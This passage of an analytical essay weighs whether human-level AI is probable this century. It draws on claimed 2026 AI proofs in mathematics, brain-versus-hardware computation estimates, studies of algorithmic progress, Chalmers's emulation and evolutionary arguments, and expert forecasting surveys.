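In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and obtained only a partial result about the proportion of zeros on the line. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and exceptions could exist while making up 0% of them.

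On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof took about six weeks with Claude and consists of some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after answering all four of Buzzard's questions. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

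Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. But he wrote in a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

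#### Yang–Mills theory and the four-dimensional sphere

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but no one had proved that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved this for the pure theory, which describes the carriers of a force without matter. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

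Matching the theorem to its specification was difficult here too. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), written by a committee of physicists, reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

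Tadeusz Balaban did much of that work in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, the model completed a very long and difficult programme whose strategy people had already found. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and expects its solution to be far off.

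In December 2026 another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that can be deformed continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the accompanying papers construct infinitely many. The mathematician Ciprian Manolescu, whose work the model drew on, said that the proof contains new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

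#### Algorithms and large programs

Two other results from 2026 are closer to the original programming test. One concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total weight that connects every point in a network. The task is easy to specify, and students learn several programs for it. No one knew whether a program that makes no random choices could always find the tree in time proportional to the number of possible links. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

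The other result involves a large program. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript software, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. The old program served as a detailed specification, so Claude did not have to decide what the software should do, but a novice could not have done the work however long they took.

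### What this does to the 2012 argument

These results remove the evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues gave against the first premise. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) urge caution about how mathematicians use AI, but also write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

A sceptic could reply that programming and proof turned out not to need much intelligence, though the people who chose them as the test in 2012 are badly placed to say so. Vinge complained about this kind of reply in his comment, writing that past milestones were "not trivial, except as claimed to be so after they were attained".

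The results also weaken the suggestion that human minds exceed the limits of ordinary computers. They cannot refute it, because an ordinary computer could eventually find any formal proof that exists by blind search. But if human minds did exceed those limits, one might expect that to give people an advantage in mathematics, and ordinary computers have now found proofs that people had tried and failed to find.

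Still, success in programming supports the first premise less strongly than failure counted against it. The authors picked programming because it seemed "positively ideal for computing machines", so failure at it suggested that machines would probably fail at other tasks too. Machines that can program may still fail at tasks that suit them less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines had a 90% chance of mastering formal reasoning by 2026 if human-level AI is coming within the century, and a 60% chance if it is not. Someone who initially thought human-level AI within the century was 50% likely should raise that to 60% after seeing machines succeed, but should have lowered it to 20% if they had failed.

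Programming and mathematics suit machines largely because a computer can check the answers. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala makes this point about the Yang–Mills proof in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. The target was fixed, a strategy existed, and a computer could verify the argument line by line. He argues that choosing the right principles for a theory of quantum gravity differs because nobody has yet stated what must be proved.

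Jejjala's example is a harder test than the first premise requires, since the average person cannot find a theory of quantum gravity either. But the average person can do many ordinary things for which no automatic check exists, such as calming an upset child or judging whether a stranger is telling the truth. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not be evidence that it could do those things.

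## Hardware speed and progress in methods

Part of the 2012 case against the first premise was that slow hardware could not be the obstacle, because computers were already far faster than brains and still could not program as well as a novice. Machines have since learned to program, but a sceptic can make the same argument about any ability they still lack.

### Brains and computers

Computers' biggest advantage over brains is signal speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, about a million times slower than the wiring in a computer. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor completes billions of cycles.

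However, the brain has some 86 billion neurons that work at the same time, joined by at least 100 trillion synapses. Total operations per second and memory are therefore better measures of what a system can compute. On both measures, the hardware that AI researchers used in 2012 was well behind the brain. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, on two GTX 580 graphics cards made for video games.

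| | Human brain | One GTX 580 card |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 m/s | Around 10⁸ m/s |
| Cycles per second | A few hundred at most, for each neuron | About 1.5 billion |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ on common estimates | At most 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Memory | Tens of terabytes, if a synapse stores a few bits | 3 gigabytes |

The card did fewer operations per second than the lowest of these estimates for the brain. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable connections, less than a millionth as many as the brain.

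Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ by a factor of 10,000 because nobody knows how much of the brain's physical activity matters for thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job and scaled up by size to the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations per second in 1988 and 10¹⁴ about a decade later. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated 10¹⁸ for simulating the firing of every neuron, and much more for simulating its chemistry. But copying a brain in such detail may take far more computing power than running an equally able machine.

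### Forecasts from hardware trends

Older forecasts were about when a computer at a given price would match the brain. In 1988 Moravec expected a 1,000-dollar machine to do 10¹³ operations per second by 2030, and a 700-dollar graphics card did so in 2017. Kurzweil expected 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for 1,000 dollars by about 2020, which did not happen.

Forecast dates depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Common estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000, so at that rate two forecasters at opposite ends of the range would disagree by about 23 years, even if they agreed about everything else.

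Knowing when hardware will match the brain is also not enough to predict when AI will reach human level. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called it "probably foolish" to expect human-level AI without such hardware, unless people were willing to accept a very slow machine. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the performance of processors for their price doubled every year. He expected researchers to find the missing methods by studying the brain.

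Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the biggest bottleneck was "software, not hardware", and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Bringsjord and colleagues agreed that speed was not enough. So did Vinge, who wrote in his comment on their chapter that the software of 2012 would be "an absurd contender" for superintelligence however fast it ran. In "The Slowdown Hypothesis", a chapter in the same book, Plebe and Perconti argued that the fastest hardware for simulating neural circuits would be useless to people who did not know what the circuits should compute.

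### How much the failure by 2012 counted

All of them were right that speed is not intelligence, but hardware may still have been inadequate in 2012. Some methods need a great deal of computation before they work at all. Until researchers have that much, they can't tell whether a method is failing because the hardware is too slow or because it needs a new idea.

How much the failure counted depends on how likely it was if human-level AI is feasible this century. Call that claim F. Let q be the probability, if F is true, that human-level AI takes far more training computation than anyone had used by 2012. Let c be the chance that researchers would have succeeded by 2012 if it takes no more than that. Then

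P(failure | F) = q + (1 − q)(1 − c).

If F is false, failure was certain. Suppose someone starts at even odds on F and sets c at 90%. If they are sure that the hardware of 2012 was good enough, then q is 0 and failure had only a 10% chance under F, so their credence in F should fall from 50% to 9%. If they set q at 80%, failure had an 82% chance under F, and their credence should fall only to 45%. The argument from hardware is therefore strong only for people who already think that computation was not the constraint.

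The size of training runs in 2012 suggests a high value for q. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. The cards could have done at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, and the usual estimate is about 5 × 10¹⁷. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach the usual estimate in about eight minutes. By the age of twenty it would have done about 6 × 10²³ operations, over a million times that estimate.

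Training runs have grown much larger since AlexNet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That ceiling is 200 million times AlexNet's total. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and fourteen years at that rate would multiply AlexNet's computation by 270 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates about fivefold a year for the most computation-intensive models.

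Bringsjord's group could reply that much faster machines than AlexNet's existed. Titan, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2012, did about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. In a year it could have done more than 5 × 10²³, nearly as many as the twenty-year-old brain has done. This is a good reply to the claim that the hardware did not exist. But the lack of success would be evidence only if someone had tried, and nobody spent a year of Titan's time training a neural network.

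Suitable hardware was still used for other purposes for another decade. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games. The world's supply of AI computation has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because chipmakers could redirect this production to AI.

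### Separating computation from methods

A year on Titan would probably not have been enough with 2012 methods, because they used computation much less efficiently. Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

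C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is now the number of operations in its training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Three such families gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of

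e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in all, so methods account for slightly more than half of the rise. The remainder would require computation to grow about 4.5 times a year, which is close to its measured growth.

The factor of six is very uncertain, because a small change in k changes it greatly. Taken separately, the three families give factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

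Other studies use different evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests individual methods experimentally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models on one benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects further estimates, including one based on the price of running a model and a 2024 estimate by Ho and others.

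| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Price-based estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Models released 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times |
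| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 times |

The 3.5 is the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found between their first and last groups of models, converted to an annual rate. Some published estimates are much higher than any in the table. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year.

Mertens and colleagues disagree with Ho's group less about the rate of progress than about how much of it to attribute to computation and how much to methods. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation. In their data, computation grew about 5,000-fold between the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the gain from shared methods was only 7.5-fold. They found that methods played a larger role in small models, where the computation major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold.

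There are two reasons to doubt that their result describes the frontier in general. One is that the factor of 5,000 may be too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 8 × 10²³ operations by the formula that Mertens and colleagues use. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, forty times Kaplan's ceiling for most Claude models released a year or more later. OpenAI did not disclose the true figure when it released GPT-4.5. Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

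The other reason is that GPT-4.5 was not the most capable model of its time. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of models' results in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, with their capability after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's earlier model o1, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, against 142.5 for o1. GPT-4o had almost the same pretraining result as o1 and scored only 127. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 while their pretraining results hardly changed.

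These comparisons show that the gains did not come from larger-scale pretraining. They do not show that the gains required no extra computation, because reinforcement learning uses computation too, and models such as o1 use more of it when they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's own figures that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, though pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again.

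Kaplan concluded that progress in methods accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The research group METR reached a compatible result after reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year.

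### Methods that need scale

Dividing the credit this way assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation on small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that, for the most important methods, the proportion changes with the size of the run.

The 2024 study by Ho and others implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate this figure, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern methods from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for methods they had not tested raised the total to a factor of about 76.

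Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. For both, the error above some minimum falls as a power of the computation F, but it falls faster for the transformer. Write the LSTM's error as A·F^(−α) and the transformer's as B·F^(−β), with β greater than α. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of

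(A/B)^(1/β) · F^(1 − α/β).

The exponent of F is positive, so the saving grows as training runs get larger. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving for the transformer and a 3,360-fold saving for all the methods together. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

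Increasing scale can look like progress in methods even when nobody has invented anything. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input, needs about half the computation of an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers keep this design and train ever larger models, its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of about two.

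Hardware may also influence which methods researchers find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected computation to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs. On that view, the record does not show that progress in methods would stop if computation stopped growing.

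Chalmers and Bringsjord agree that the missing part was software, but it was missing partly because researchers lacked the computing power that would have shown its value. On a run of about 10¹⁵ operations, all the modern methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested were together only about eight times more efficient than an LSTM. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 2012 and tried it at that size could easily have taken it for a minor improvement.

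Insufficient computing power becomes a weaker explanation for machines' failures as training runs grow. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 160 times what a brain performs in twenty years at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and about 1.6 times what it performs at 10¹⁷. Even these runs could be too small if training also has to make up for what evolution built into the brain before birth. If they are large enough, an ability that machines still lack after them is stronger evidence against the first premise than any failure in 2012.

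## How probable is human-level AI?

Machines still lack some ordinary human abilities, but there are general reasons to think people can build machines that have them. Chalmers gave two arguments for this, one based on how the brain works and the other on how it evolved.

### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument runs:

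1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defined a machine as a system of parts that interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain appears to be one, and nothing in physics suggests that the brain is an exception. If scientists can simulate the brain's parts as closely as they like, they can emulate the whole brain, given enough knowledge and computing power. The emulation would behave much as a person does, so it would count as human-level AI for Chalmers, who judged intelligence by behaviour alone.

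J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose denied that any algorithm could match human thought, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules about symbols. Chalmers replied that AI need not be an ordinary computer program. If the brain relies on an exotic quantum process, as Penrose believed, engineers might build a device that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a brain emulation might have no real understanding, but this does not matter if AI is judged by its behaviour. The objection Chalmers took most seriously was that something nonphysical acts on the brain and nobody could copy it. He saw little evidence for this, though he did not regard the matter as settled.

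Arkady Plotnitsky, a commentator on the 2010 paper, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied by allowing more time, up to three centuries on his cautious timetable. Sandberg and Bostrom thought decades might be enough, but Chalmers was a little sceptical.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have since argued from complexity that human-level AI is impossible. They hold that engineers could build it only by emulating the brain, that emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behavior, and that no such model of a complex system can exist. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they rule out only models that use the kinds of mathematics now known. He adds that a machine does not need a perfect model of anyone's brain, since human abilities vary widely and the machine only has to fall somewhere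 within their range.

Rapaport's second point is enough to answer them. A weather model can simulate realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in London a year from today. Similarly, an emulation could behave like a possible person without predicting what any actual person will do.

### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. To exclude divine help and extraordinary luck, he specifies that evolution did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

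Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people cannot rule out that their intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck just by looking at their own history. Suppose that intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in a thousand if it evolves easily, and on one in a trillion if it does not. In a large enough universe it will arise somewhere either way, and wherever it does, intelligent beings will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. They therefore cannot tell from their history which figure is right. If it is one in a trillion, engineers who imitate evolution should expect to fail.

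One of Chalmers's two replies was that he was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss. This rule favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, so in this example it would favour easy evolution by a factor of a billion. But the rule is controversial because it would also make people almost certain, before doing any tests, of any theory that fills the universe with observers.

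His other reply was that intelligence evolved more than once on Earth. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a simple animal that lived over 500 million years ago, and octopuses evolved their problem-solving ability independently. If intelligence evolved only by a fluke, a planet with one intelligent species would not usually have a second that evolved it separately. This is better evidence, but it only concerns octopus-level intelligence, and the steps from there to human intelligence could still have been very unlikely.

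Because of these doubts, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and only secondarily on the evolutionary argument. Later events have supported the evolutionary argument's central idea, since training neural networks, like evolution, produces abilities without foresight.

Neither argument gives a date. Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that the failure of reasonable predictions should make people more cautious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". Bringsjord's group allowed a century, until 2112, so by Chalmers's estimate the first premise was already probable when they wrote.

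### What counts as human level

"As intelligent as an average human" is ambiguous. A machine might have to match an average person or an expert, at most tasks or all of them, and at mental work only or physical work too. Some forecasters also require that it cost no more, or not much more, than a human worker.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale of intelligence can settle these questions, because anyone who builds one has to decide how much each kind of task counts, and different weights could be just as reasonable.

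Whether a machine's strengths may compensate for its weaknesses matters little when it is better or worse than people at everything, but a great deal when its abilities are uneven. Suppose there are ten kinds of mental work and an average person scores 1 on each. A machine that scores 20 on seven of them and 0.5 on the other three has an average score of about 14, far above the human level, but its lowest score is half the human level. It counts as AI only if its high scores may make up for its low ones.

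The choice of standard also affects the second premise. A low standard makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but a machine that only just meets that standard may be unable to build anything more intelligent than people. A defender of the whole argument therefore has to use the same standard throughout.

### Uneven ability in 2026

Current systems are about as uneven as the machine in this example. In *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

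Simple physical work is another weakness of AI. In a debate late that month, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by the following year AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Many teenagers can already fold laundry at that speed and learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon.

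A third weakness is learning on the job. New employees get better over months by making mistakes and watching colleagues. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack these basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could take over all white-collar work.

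Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Many forecasts rely on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Naam found that on real work at OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, and such tasks are tidier than most work. However, his data concern research tasks that an average person could not do either, so they are stronger evidence against expert-level AI than against AI at the level of an average person.

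#### Whether it has already arrived

Some people think machines have already reached the human level. Prakash Narayanan, who hosts a show about AI, told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that AI may already be smarter than any individual human. There is a reasonable case for the weaker claim that AI has reached the level of an average person. Chalmers required only an average person's intelligence, judged by behaviour, and the average person cannot program, prove theorems or answer questions about every academic subject. Landgrebe and Smith, although they think human-level AI is impossible, called mastery of language sufficient for it.

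Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the main reason for doubt. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests are informative about people because a person's score may go along with other abilities, and nobody has shown that the same abilities go together in a machine. The mathematician and video maker Grant Sanderson anticipated this in 2023, when Patel asked him whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. He expected the medal to be one more benchmark, and Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

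Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from a machine's strange errors that it lacks general intelligence. People cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But the first premise compares machines with people, so a machine's failures at ordinary human tasks matter more than a person's failures at tasks that suit machines. AI has probably reached human level if that means matching an average person at most mental tasks, but not if it means matching that person at every ordinary mental task, including learning a job.

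### Surveys of researchers

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports the survey closest in time to the 2012 dispute. In 2012 and 2013, they asked 170 people when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers gave even odds by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, well within the century that Bringsjord's group allowed. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and were probably more optimistic than most researchers.

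*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by inviting people who had recently published at six leading venues. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them replied. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider whether this was feasible, even if nobody adopted it, and to assume that no major disruption held back science. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

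Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The question about occupations did not include the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, and it came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded respondents of difficulties they overlook when they think about "every task".

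The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the second group's gave the same chance within 34 years.

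AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. The combined answers give a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The same survey included forecasts that are easier to check. The respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did both within about three years. They also expected it to need 17 years to install the wiring in a new house, and that forecast may turn out to be much more accurate. Mathematics is where machines have improved most, so one should not bring every other date forward by the same proportion.

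### The expert panel of 2026

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters (people with a record of accurately predicting world events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

In April and May 2026, the panellists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human worker.

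The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is not the date by which the experts expected even odds, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not happen before 2100. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives roughly:

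| By | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The chance of human-level AI reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median of many people's forecasts does not have to behave like one person's forecast.

The panel may have been too cautious. It answered before the mathematical results of the second half of 2026. The question also required most panellists to agree, which could take years after the system appeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters in an earlier study underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

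A more optimistic group of forecasters was roughly right about benchmarks in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey of these forecasters helps track a worldview in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities, so people who find that view plausible may have been more likely to take part. Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores also do not prove that someone can predict when AI will master everything the benchmarks leave out.

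### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasters sharply revised their predicted dates in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel accepts that machines have mostly solved well-defined problems and have not founded new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want a training method that gives measurably better results, which they can find by persistently trying many ideas.

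His forecast for other fields also depends on his expectation that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Someone who doubts this has little reason to accept the 2030 date, but may still expect human-level AI later in the century.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the change even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

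These revisions are not independent evidence. Lifland's group named a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic as the biggest influence on its new dates, and Patel cited it too. If METR overestimated that pace, several forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. He disagrees with the earlier forecasts mainly about how much AI research can speed up as AI improves if the supply of computing power is fixed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected it to take about 30 years to automate "literally everything" that people can do remotely. His date is now about 15 years earlier, though he is still one of the more cautious forecasters.

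*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives some of Erdil's earlier reasons for caution. He thought that common sense, acting independently and routine physical work were harder for machines than mathematics and programming. This is Moravec's paradox. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving how animals see and move, while people have done mathematics for only a few thousand, so the abilities that feel effortless may be the most complex and the last that machines acquire. Results since then fit this pattern well.

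The different dates partly reflect different questions:

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
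| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100, with even odds by about 2057 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

But better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.

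### How probable the premise is

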